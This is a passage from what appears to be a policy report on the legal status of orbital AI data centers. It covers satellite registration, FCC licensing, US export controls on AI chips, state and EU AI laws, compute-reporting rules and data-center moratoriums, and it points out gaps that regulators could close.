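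Satellites are harder to reflag than ships. A shipowner can move a vessel from one register to another, but a satellite's state of registry has to be one of its launching states. Hermida (2003) describes this as a common criticism of the Registration Convention, because a buyer's country may have had no part in the launch and so can't register the satellite. Hermida thinks lawyers can solve the problem by interpreting the convention in light of general international law, without amending it. The restriction is partly useful for AI governance, because a developer that launched from Florida under American registration couldn't later transfer its satellites to the register of a country that had no part in the launch. But it could still sell them to a foreign operator, which would leave the United States with jurisdiction over hardware that the foreign operator controls.

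Liability also makes a lax register risky for the state that offers it. The state of registry is always a launching state, and the Liability Convention sets no cap on compensation. If a large piece of a satellite fell on a city, a small country that had registered it could owe more than it could afford. That risk gives the country a reason to demand insurance and check that satellites will burn up safely, but no reason to ask what they compute, so liability protects better against falling debris than against dangerous AI.

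### Permission to serve a market

Registering a satellite in a permissive country is also less useful if the satellite can't reach paying customers. Most satellite operators need permission from each country they serve by radio, which gives governments some control over satellites that other states have licensed.

American control of this kind is fairly weak. Since 1997 the FCC has presumed that it should admit a satellite system licensed by a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), if the service is one the United States agreed to open to competition. Otherwise, the applicant must show that American companies can compete in the relevant foreign markets. The FCC generally applies the same technical rules to foreign systems as to American ones and considers national security and law enforcement. It can attach conditions and, in exceptional cases, refuse access. The International Center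 for Law & Economics (2026) nonetheless describes access for systems from WTO members as involving "minimal regulatory friction". The government can ask about AI during this procedure, but no standing rule requires it to.

Another FCC proposal concerns who owns a satellite rather than which country licensed it. Simpson Thacher's *The Federal Communications Commission Proposes Modernized Space Licensing Rules* (2025) explains that satellite networks and other regulated companies would have to certify whether a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs them, even indirectly. That could expose a Chinese company behind a satellite licensed in a small neutral state. It would not identify the American developer in the example, because neither its American owner nor the permissive state is a foreign adversary.

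The FCC's newest proposal would do even less about flags of convenience. *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the commission is due to vote in December 2026 on whether to seek comment on it. Under the proposal, foreign satellite companies would face the same types of restrictions in the United States that their home countries impose on American operators. Carr complains that some countries treat American satellite companies differently from their own. If a country were lenient to everyone, the FCC would have no restrictions to copy.

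The proposal could even work against limits on flags of convenience, because the strictest new conditions come from Europe. Lupi and de Sá e Frade report that the draft EU Space Act would allow companies that first process data from space to provide it in the EU only if it came from satellites in the EU's register, though they expect the wording to change. The draft Digital Networks Act would apply to satellites whose radio frequencies depend on a filing by a non-EU country. According to the FCC's notice, the operator would have to show that this country "implements tools for immediate accountability in case of unlawful use". This requirement comes closer than any of the American proposals to testing how well a flag country supervises operators.

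The United States has told the EU that the original draft of the Space Act would impose "unacceptable regulatory burdens" on American companies. If the United States responded with matching restrictions, European governments might weaken the Act's conditions to protect their own operators. They could also keep the conditions and accept American rules as equivalent, which the draft Act allows and the United States has requested.

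Unlike a satellite internet company, an orbital data center could avoid many of these rules by sending its answers by laser to a ground station in the permissive state, and from there to customers by undersea cable. The satellite would have no radio link to the customers' countries, so their ordinary satellite licensing would not apply, though their rules on AI services still could apply. The draft Space Act might also apply, because it covers data from space and not only the radio signals that carry it.

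### The objection from poorer countries

Some writers worry less about a lack of law than about a few companies taking a resource that belongs to everyone. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* points out that low orbit is finite and already crowded. The number of tracked objects there passed 24,000 in 2025, up 76% since 2019, and in six months Starlink satellites made 145,000 manoeuvres to avoid collisions. SpaceX has a licence for a million satellites, while LaRivee and Petit count nearly 18,000 now in orbit.

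The Space Review calls for a moratorium on large orbital data centers until an inclusive international framework exists. It argues that American companies are running short of power, water and local consent at home, and are solving the problem by using orbits they share with countries that nobody has consulted. By the time poorer countries can launch their own satellites, the best orbits may be full or too dangerous to use. Countries that rely on foreign rockets would also have little say over the cost.

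The Outer Space Treaty gives this objection some support. Under Article I, the use of space is to benefit all countries and is "the province of all mankind". Article II rules out national appropriation "by means of use or occupation", and a fleet that filled several orbital shells might make them impractical for anyone else to use. Article IX requires states to pay due regard to one another's interests. But Article I also makes space free for all states to use, and no article requires a country to get the others' consent before it licenses satellites. SpaceX has also said it claims no exclusive right to any orbit. The treaty would help a poorer country ask for consultations, but would not give it a veto.

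The Space Review rejects the idea that poorer countries would benefit from renting orbital computing instead of building their own data centers, because the supplier's government could cut them off. During the conflict between the United States and Iran, commercial satellite operators stopped selling images of the region under pressure from the American government. A country whose hospitals or banks ran on American orbital computers could lose access in the same way.

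This example is also evidence against the idea of a legal vacuum. Sharma fears that orbital AI would be immune to governments' "kill-switches", while The Space Review warns that a powerful government could cut off everyone else. The imagery ban supports the second concern, at least for companies with close ties to Washington. The American government could have a great deal of control over an American orbital data center, while a poorer country would have little.

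## Export controls on AI chips sent to space

Under American law, launching a chip into space does not count as exporting it. A satellite launched from Florida is therefore treated mostly like a data center in Texas. In both cases, the owner needs no export licence for the chips, and foreign customers can rent them over a network. Orbit also adds a loophole that data centers on the ground lack, which could let a company with a Chinese parent acquire restricted chips that nobody could legally ship to it without a licence. But chips in orbit are almost impossible to smuggle.

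### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They apply to foreign companies as well as American ones, and to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

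In the regulations' list of controlled goods, entry 3A090 covers chips above certain levels of computing performance, including the Nvidia H100 that flew on Starcloud-1, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on where the chips are going and who will receive them. Shipments to China need a licence, and since November 2023 so do shipments to any company, in any country, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. This headquarters rule also covers Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5, a list of countries under American arms embargoes.

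In January 2025 BIS moved part of the headquarters rule into a new worldwide licence requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule, which it stopped enforcing four months later. Exporters were then unsure whether the headquarters rule still applied to the most powerful chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that it did. The January 2025 change also made the rule stricter. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, an exporter can now break it without knowing that the buyer has a Chinese parent.

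BIS can still approve sales. It previously presumed that it would refuse applications to send certain AI chips to China, but since 15 January 2026 it has reviewed them case by case under strict conditions, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

### A launch from the United States

Section 734.13 of the regulations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Export*, defines an export as a shipment out of the United States "in any manner", except for the activities listed in section 734.18. The first activity listed there, in BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, is "Launching a spacecraft, launch vehicle, payload, or other item into space." A chip on an American satellite therefore needs no export licence to be launched from Florida.

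BIS could not close this exception on its own because Congress put it into law. An FAA guide quotes the statute, under which a payload is not an export "because of the launch". The exception predates plans to rent out AI chips in orbit. The law had similar wording even before Congress amended it in 1998, according to a legislative history from CustomsMobile.

Under the statute, bringing a chip back from orbit is also not in itself an export or import. But the statute does not cover sales, and selling the satellite to a foreigner can still be an export.

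### A foreign launch site

Sending a chip abroad for launch is an ordinary export to the country with the launch site. The argument that this country is only a stop on the way to space looks weak. Section 734.13 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treats goods in transit as exports to their final destination, but it refers to a destination "identified in the EAR", and the EAR's licence rules are organised by country and do not list space.

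BIS has already dealt with a similar problem at sea, when space companies asked how the regulations apply to rockets launched from platforms in international waters. BIS answered in its *Export Administration Regulations* (2024), a revision of the controls on space hardware, that a shipment to such a platform is an export to the country that owns it, controls it or has someone operate it on its behalf. BIS could take the same approach to sales in orbit, assigning them to a country based on who is in charge, without waiting for a new treaty.

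A company that ships a whole satellite abroad must follow more rules than one that ships only chips. The same revision sets out the main entries for space hardware.

| Hardware | Entry | Destinations that need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civilian satellites | 9A515.a.5 | Most countries, though exporters can use an exception for some allies |
| Satellites that assemble or service others | 9A515.a.4 | All except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom |
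| The most radiation-resistant chips | 9A515.d | Most countries |
| Radiators, coolant pumps and batteries designed for satellites | 9A515.y | Mainly China, Russia and Venezuela |

AI1 would probably count as an ordinary satellite. Robots that assembled Starcloud's proposed station would fall under the stricter entry for servicing spacecraft. It is less clear whether BIS would classify an AI chip inside a finished satellite as a listed chip or as one part of a spacecraft. The distinction hardly matters for exports to China, which need a licence either way.

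The controls on radiation-hardened chips would do little to restrict orbital data centers. The lower of the two categories covers chips that are rated for at least 100,000 rad and can survive certain destructive particle strikes. That dose is over 130 times what Google expects its AI chips to receive in five years in orbit, so developers can use ordinary chips behind shielding instead.

The State Department's separate rules on military technology also cover helping to mount any satellite on a rocket or investigate a failed launch. An American company would need the department's approval to help a foreign launch provider with either, even for a civilian satellite.

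### When a satellite changes hands

Section 734.13 also applies to satellites already in orbit. A person in the United States exports a spacecraft by transferring its registration, control or ownership to certain foreigners, even though nothing crosses a border. For most satellites, the recipient has to be in a D:5 country or be a national of one, but for satellites that assemble or service others, a recipient in any foreign country counts. BIS's *Reexport* contains a similar rule for sellers outside the United States.

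Selling an orbiting AI1 to a company in Beijing would therefore need a licence. Selling it to an independent company in Singapore would not be an export, although shipping the same satellite to Singapore before launch would be. Changing only the registration is a less likely route, because a satellite's new state of registry must be one of its launching states.

The hard case is a Singapore company with a parent in Beijing. A dealer who ships AI chips to the company's office needs a licence under the headquarters rule. If an American operator instead sells it a satellite already in orbit with the same chips on board, the transfer rule applies only to buyers who are in China or are Chinese nationals, and it does not mention parent companies. The Singapore company might also buy chips in the United States, have them built into a satellite there and launch it from Florida. The headquarters rule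 covers destinations outside the United States, but the chips would leave the country only by launch, which is not an export. On a literal reading, a Chinese group could acquire thousands of restricted chips without any export taking place.

BIS could reasonably argue that if engineers in Beijing send the satellite its commands, the seller has transferred control to people in China, which is an export. The FAA would also have to license a launch from Florida, which would give the government a chance to object. The group could get much the same result by keeping its chips in a Texas data center, although American officials could enter that building but not a satellite. Neither BIS nor a court appears to have ruled on such a case.

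The meaning of "control" is also uncertain for an orbital data center. One company might steer the satellite while another decides what its chips compute. If control means only steering, an American operator could lease all the computers to a Chinese customer and still control the satellite.

The rules for military satellites are simpler. Under CustomsMobile's *Special controls on vessels, aircraft and satellites*, transferring the registration or control of a satellite on the US Munitions List to any foreign person is an export, wherever the satellite is. BIS could write a similar rule for satellites that carry restricted AI chips. The launch statute would not prevent this, because it exempts launch and reentry but not a change of owner or operator.

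### Renting chips in orbit

A foreign customer can use a satellite's chips without buying the satellite. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies have worked on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) says that foreign developers can therefore train AI models on advanced American chips, and that BIS "has no authority to require a license". On this view, SpaceX could rent AI1 satellites to a Chinese company as freely as it could rent servers in Memphis.

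The May 2026 guidance covers who receives chips, not who rents them, so it does not change this. A Chinese cloud company with a data center in Malaysia needs a licence for new chips, but a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent can buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. The guidance also lets "bona fide operators of data centers" keep using chips they already have until BIS tells them otherwise. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators". BIS also did not explain whether a satellite can be a data center for this purpose.

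Congress is considering several bills that could affect chips in orbit, but by early December 2026 none of them had become law.

The Remote Access Security Act would make the biggest difference. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). It has been in the Senate since the next day. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access, which Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* summarises as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection. That definition should cover a chip in orbit, because it depends on the user and the connection. The launch exception wouldn't cover a satellite operator renting out a chip, since that is a separate act from launching it. BIS would still have to write the rules after the bill became law.

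Two other bills would do less about orbit. The Chip Security Act would require location verification and reporting for advanced AI chips, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports stricter controls. If the final law ties that requirement to exports, it will not cover chips launched from Florida. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports of less advanced AI chips will not facilitate remote access by unauthorized users before it approves a licence (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). This would not cover chips launched from the United States either, because they do not need that licence.

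In July, Senate leaders were expected to add both of these bills to the annual defense bill, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), which did not mention the Remote Access Security Act. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's version had only passed committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Banks was still urging the Senate to act in early December (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

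The mildest proposal is the Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that it would allow cloud companies to voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse. The bill would produce no reports from an orbital operator that chose not to look for misuse.

### Smuggling on the ground and in orbit

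Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) describes lawmakers' concern that Chinese companies get restricted chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. The senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

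This kind of smuggling works because an intermediary can buy a server legally and then ship it to someone else, which nobody can do with a server in orbit. The chip stays on its satellite until both burn up, so it has no second-hand market. The operator also has to buy the chip from one of a few suppliers and book a launch with one of a few companies, which gives governments two chances to ask who it is for. A US official worried only about physical diversion would have good reason to prefer an orbital data center to one in Southeast Asia.

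A company could still use satellites to hide chip smuggling. It might buy 1,000 chips for its satellites, launch 800 and sell the rest. Inspectors can compare serial numbers in a data center on the ground with the sales records, but they can't open a satellite after launch, so they would have to count the chips beforehand to catch this fraud.

Putting chips in orbit therefore makes controls on the chips themselves easier to enforce, as long as someone checks before launch, but it barely changes the problem of remote access. If Congress bans remote access, customers could still evade the ban by using false identities or renting computing time through intermediaries, whether the chips are in Texas or in orbit.

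### Chinese chips on Chinese rockets

American export controls constrain a country much less if it makes its own chips and launches its own satellites. China does both, and it doesn't need an American licence to launch its own chips on its own rockets.

The United States can still try to limit how many good chips China makes. The MATCH Act, a bill that FDD Action supports, aims to align allied countries' controls on a type of lithography machine that chip factories use to print circuits. Chip smuggling suggests that the existing limits matter, since Chinese companies would have less reason to risk it if domestic chips were plentiful and just as good.

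Inefficient chips are also a bigger handicap in orbit than on the ground. A data center on Earth can make up for them by using more electricity. In orbit, each extra kilowatt requires more solar panel and radiator, so a chip that uses twice as much power for the same work roughly doubles the weight to launch. China would also need a cheap way to launch that weight, and Forethought sees no near-term rival to Starship. China doesn't need American permission to build orbital data centers, but it will probably pay more for them than SpaceX does.

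On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not giving foreigners access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

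The draft does not appear to settle whether orbit counts as overseas. If "overseas" means anywhere outside Chinese territory, a Chinese company would need a licence to load a restricted model onto its own satellite. That would be odd, because China keeps jurisdiction over satellites on its register and no foreigner would have received the model. If foreign customers only sent questions to the satellite and got answers back, the service would resemble the online access that the draft does not restrict.

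A Chinese developer who put a restricted model on a Starmind satellite would be placing a copy on American hardware, under American jurisdiction. That looks like overseas deployment even if orbit itself does not count as overseas. If the Chinese government goes by who controls the satellite, as BIS did with launch platforms at sea, it may never have to decide whether orbit counts.

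## AI laws and compute governance applied to orbit

Most AI laws would still apply to a training run that moved to orbit, because they attach to the developer, the market or the people whose data the developer uses. Moving to orbit would avoid rules written about buildings, mainly bans on new data centers and reporting rules that define a cluster of chips by its site.

The table below covers a hypothetical American developer that moves one large training run from a data center in Texas to American-registered satellites but keeps the same staff, headquarters and customers.

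| Rule | What it attaches to | Does orbit escape it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer that trains the model | No | The size of the training run counts, not its location |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, if the model has a link to New York | No, if New Yorkers can use the model | Offering the model there is enough of a link |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | The developer that trains the model | No | Auditors examine the developer's records, which stay on the ground |
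| EU AI Act | The EU market, and output used in the EU | No | The computer's location is not part of the test |
| GDPR | Companies with an EU presence, and people in the EU | No | It applies wherever the company processes the data |
| Identity checks on cloud customers (proposed) | American companies that rent out computing | Only if the developer owns the satellites | A developer using its own chips is nobody's customer, in orbit or in Texas |
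| Agreed limits on capability (hypothetical) | The model, and the labs that sign | No | A test of the model gives the same result wherever the lab trained it |
| Federal moratorium on data centers (proposed) | Stationary equipment on a site | Yes | A satellite is not stationary and has no site |
| Local moratoriums | Land | Yes | No town has authority over an orbit |
| Reports on large clusters (revoked) | Machines in one data center | Yes | Separate satellites are not in one data center |

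### Laws that bind the developer

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only a handful of models have used that much computation so far, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

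SB 53 applies to any person who has trained or started to train such a model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The count of calculations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, so a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by doing part of the work in orbit. This matters because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate huge numbers of answers, and satellites are better suited to generating answers than to the original training run. In van Berkel's crude model, 8,000 satellites arranged in a cube would take about 230 days to perform 10²⁶ training calculations, while the same number of racks on the ground would take 14 hours.

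A developer carries out its SB 53 duties on the ground. It must publish a report with each new model it releases and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers above the revenue threshold must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries cover even models that a company runs on its own satellites and never releases.

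New York's law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state (New York State Senate, 2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such limit, and that the clause could protect New York from a claim that it is unconstitutionally regulating business in other states. Moving a training run to orbit could occasionally take a model outside New York's law. For example, if a developer used a model only in its Texas offices, training it in orbit instead of in a New York data center might remove its only link to the state. Moving the run to Texas would have the same effect, and the law would apply again once the developer offered the model to New Yorkers.

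Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor checks whether the developer is complying with the act's safety requirements, mostly from documents and internal controls. An auditor would have to rely on the operator's data to confirm which chips in orbit ran a particular job, but the act doesn't require auditors to inspect chips on the ground either.

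Crowell & Moring reads all three laws as covering any developer whose models users in those states can access, which would include a foreign company with foreign satellites. Collecting a fine from such a company could be difficult, and the fines are small. New York and Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At Forethought's prices, $3 million is about what the chips and servers on one AI1 satellite would cost.

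Developers are more likely to escape state AI laws through federal action than by moving computing to orbit. In December 2025 the White House told the FCC to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers it unclear whether the FCC could do this without clear authority from Congress.

### Laws that follow the market and people

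The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under *Article 2*, it also applies to foreign companies when people use their systems' output in the EU. *Recital 22* gives the example of an EU company that contracts work to a foreign firm, which does it with an AI system outside the EU. The Act would still apply if the foreign firm ran that system on a satellite. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this part of Article 2.

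Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act would not apply if an American company trained a dangerous model in orbit and used it only in its American offices, just as it would not apply if the company did the training in Texas. Article 2 also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments that want to process sensitive data away from foreign networks may be among the first customers for orbital data centers, so some early orbital AI could fall outside the Act because of who uses it.

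The GDPR covers AI developers that process personal data. Article 3 of the regulation has two main tests:

- If a company has an establishment in the EU, the law covers processing connected with that establishment's activities, even if the computers are elsewhere.
- If it has none, the law still covers the personal data of people in the EU when the company offers them goods or services or monitors their behaviour there.

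An American chatbot that served Europeans from a satellite would pass the second test even if the company had no European office. Article 3 also covers a company established somewhere that an EU country's law applies under international law, such as an embassy. This part of Article 3 depends on where the company is established, and no company has its offices on a satellite, so it would not apply just because a satellite was on the French register and under French jurisdiction.

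The D.C. Bar's *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?* starts its analysis of privacy law from the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national claims to space. That ban has little effect on the GDPR, because neither of the main tests for whether the GDPR applies requires the computer to be on European territory.

It is still unsettled whether sending personal data to orbit counts as an international transfer. Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* argues that companies' risk officers can't approve orbital processing until they have an answer. The article wrongly suggests that the answer could change with the country below the satellite, but it is probably right that unclear law would make cautious customers avoid orbital data centers. That would hurt an operator who moved to orbit to escape regulation.

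### Territory, nationality and the 775 data centers

Governments usually claim authority over a data center because it is on their territory. This territorial principle also covers conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects in the country. Under the nationality principle, a government can regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Several countries already apply this principle to data. The United States and China, for example, can order their companies to hand over data stored in other countries.

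Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how much of the world's computing the nationality principle covers. They searched 193 countries, not including the United States, for data center projects that existed or were planned as of the third quarter of 2024. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, representing $360 billion of investment. For each project, they looked for the company that ran the site or provided its cloud services. They used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity because few projects publish their number of chips.

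American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment, and 56% of the investment in projects described as AI-related. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total, and companies from the host country 11%. The researchers then added the computing inside the United States, which they put at 54% of the world total. American authority could therefore cover:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

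The 76% figure is only a rough guide. The researchers could not identify the operator for 36% of the investment, and they probably missed many data centers in China. They also counted planned projects that companies may never build. The 54% figure comes from Synergy Research Group's data on hyperscale data centers, the very large sites run mostly by big cloud companies, and may not hold for all computing.

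The study's reasoning applies to satellites, although it includes none. When an American company runs a data center in India, both governments have a claim to authority over it. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would probably have to negotiate with the host country before acting on its claim. An American-operated satellite on the American register has no host country, and both its registration and its operator's nationality put it under American authority.

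Moving AI computing to orbit would strengthen the American government's position and weaken the position of countries that now host American data centers. India and the European Union have encouraged local data centers partly to gain more control over their digital infrastructure. If American companies served those markets from orbit, Indian and European regulators could still regulate the service, but they would have no building to inspect or close.

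A satellite with a foreign operator and registration would be harder for the United States to regulate. The American government could control the supply of chips, or claim authority over a model that caused serious harm in the country. But a legal claim does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues point out that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements with other governments.

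### Checks on customers and limits on models

Proposals to regulate AI through cloud companies also rely on the nationality principle. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Richardson and colleagues describe broader proposals in which cloud companies would also keep records of computing use, check whether AI developers keep their commitments, and cut off those that break the rules.

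The Commerce Department's proposal would apply to any American company that rents out computing power, so SpaceX would have to check its customers whether the chips were in Memphis or in orbit. It would not cover a company that trained models on its own chips. This could be a large gap in orbit, because SpaceX plans the biggest fleet, owns the AI developer xAI, and might use much of the fleet itself. But xAI's data centers on the ground are outside the proposal for the same reason.

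Rules could also apply to models instead of chips. For example, AI labs might agree not to train models above a certain level of capability until they could show they had adequate safeguards. Moving training to orbit would not change what the model could do, so the limit would still apply.

Outsiders checking compliance would need access to the model more than to the chips. A lab could use its satellites to hide a model that exceeded the limit, but it could also hide one in an ordinary data center.

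### Compute rules that assume a building

Compute governance proposals often rely on three sources of information about a data center: reports on large clusters, records of electricity use and site visits. Each would lose some or all of its legal basis in orbit.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

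1. The machines were in a single data center.
2. The network connecting them ran at more than 100 gigabits per second.
3. Together, they could perform at least 10²⁰ calculations per second.

By van Berkel's figures, about 400 satellites of 100 kilowatts each would have enough computing power. They would fail the first condition because they would not be in a single data center. They might also fail the second, on connection speed, because the lasers now on Starlink satellites run at about 100 gigabits per second.

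In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a new definition that dropped the single-data-center requirement but raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. Google's planned cluster would count if its links reached their target of 10 terabits per second. Starlink's current lasers are too slow for a constellation using them to qualify, however many satellites it had. Excluding such a constellation is reasonable if the government cares only about training, because the network is too slow to train models efficiently. But the constellation could run millions of copies of a dangerous model without appearing in the reports.

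Electricity records are harder to verify for a data center in orbit. On the ground, a power company knows how much electricity it sells to a data center, and a government can ask for its records without relying on the AI developer. A satellite makes its own power, so only the operator has detailed records. A law could require the operator to hand them over, but the government would have no power company's records to compare them with. Data centers on the ground that run on their own gas turbines already create part of this problem, although their gas suppliers still have records of what they buy.

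Moving data centers to orbit would weaken site visits more than other forms of oversight. Inspectors usually get their authority from a right to enter premises or from a permit condition, but a satellite has no premises they can enter and needs no building permit. The government would still have authority over the control room and offices, and over the chips before launch. It could also make inspections before launch a condition of a satellite or launch licence, but published accounts of the Starmind licence mention no such condition.

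### A moratorium that stops at the atmosphere

A ban on new data centers gives developers the strongest legal reason to move to orbit. Tokos writes in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* (2026) that technology leaders already pitch orbital data centers as an answer to community backlash. By March 2026, more than 100 American communities had adopted moratoriums on data centers and 12 states were considering them, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

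The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026, would extend the ban to the whole country. Developers could not build or upgrade AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June.

The bill defines a data center as "buildings, equipment, structures, and other stationary items" on a single site or on connected sites. The AI1 satellite would fall outside this definition because it moves at more than seven kilometres per second and has no site. A court could perhaps apply "stationary" only to the last item in the list, but the word "other" suggests that it also describes the equipment and structures. AI1 would meet some of the other criteria, since it uses liquid cooling and its chips draw far more than the 20 kilowatts per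 rack mentioned in the bill. A single AI1 falls well short of the bill's 20-megawatt power threshold, but the bill also covers any site used for AI "at scale", whatever its power.

The bill's sponsors anticipated that developers might move abroad, so a separate part of the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. But a launch from the United States is not legally an export, so the ban would not stop an American developer from putting new chips in orbit. Orbit could become the only place where the developer could add chips without waiting for the safeguards the bill would require.

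A moratorium on new data centers on the ground would also make orbit more attractive to developers. Forethought estimates that if launch cost $250 per kilogram, a gigawatt of orbital computing would cost about 28% more than a gigawatt on the ground with a grid connection. That premium is a good reason to build on the ground when doing so is legal, but under a moratorium, a developer's alternative to orbit would be no new data center at all.

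Launch capacity would still limit how much computing could move to orbit. The Starship flights that regulators had approved by May 2026 could carry about half a gigawatt of computing a year, which is 5 to 15% of the growth in American data centers that a complete ban would stop. A moratorium passed soon would therefore work fairly well at first but become less effective as launches increased. Most of the remaining growth would go to the few companies with access to cheap rockets.

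The problem would be worse with an international treaty. Suppose the major powers agreed to cap the electricity used at each AI data center and let inspectors visit listed sites. Treaties normally apply throughout a country's territory, and orbit doesn't belong to any country. If the treaty didn't mention satellites, a country could argue that it was free to launch as many AI chips as it liked. Closing that gap would be harder than amending a national law, because amending a treaty generally requires the agreement of the countries that signed it, and those with the largest orbital fleets would have the most to lose from the change.

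### Naming operators instead of places

Drafters could avoid most of this problem by regulating operators instead of sites. The moratorium bill already has suitable wording in its export ban, which covers hardware for use in a data center or "otherwise in the training or deployment of artificial intelligence models at scale". If the moratorium stopped American companies from adding computing for those purposes anywhere, it would cover satellites. The bill's proposed federal review of AI products would also cover models trained in orbit, because it would apply to the product wherever it was trained.

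The sponsors will probably have a chance to change the definition. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* described the bill as unlikely to pass in the current Congress, which ends in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. Because American laws are presumed to apply only within the country's borders, a new bill would more reliably cover orbital data centers if it named orbit explicitly.

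Countries have agreed to similar wording in older treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits certain nuclear tests at any place under a country's "jurisdiction or control" and specifically mentions outer space. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to apply its criminal law to prohibited acts by its citizens anywhere in the world. An AI treaty that used both approaches would cover satellites on a member's register. If it also extended the second approach from citizens to companies, it would cover satellites that a member's companies had registered elsewhere.

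A treaty that covered orbital data centers would not bind an operator from a country that stayed out of it, but neither would a rule about data centers on the ground. It would also be harder to monitor than a ban on construction, because observers can easily see a half-built data center but not a change in what a satellite computes. The case for including orbit is strongest before large fleets exist, when most governments would give up very little by agreeing to it.

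## Earlier attempts to put computers and satellites out of legal reach

Only a few companies have tried to put computers or satellites beyond a government's rules. The closest precedent for an orbital data center is a 2018 launch by Swarm Technologies, an American start-up that sent up four satellites from India after the FCC refused permission. The FCC found out within two months and made the company pay $900,000, but the satellites stayed in orbit. The best-known attempt on Earth, a server business on an old sea fort, failed mainly because few customers wanted what it sold. The best evidence that evasion can last comes from shipping.

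### HavenCo

In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs opened HavenCo on Sealand, a Second World War gun platform seven miles off the British coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality. HavenCo offered to host data that other countries banned or that their courts might demand, such as gambling sites and company records. It prohibited spam, hacking and child pornography.

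*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) reconstructs HavenCo's history from company documents and the founders' later accounts. The founders predicted revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year, but they got about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. They had told the press that nitrogen would fill the server rooms to keep intruders out, but the rooms had no nitrogen and few servers. When the company that ran HavenCo's cable connection went bankrupt, HavenCo had to rely on a satellite link about as fast as a good home connection of the time.

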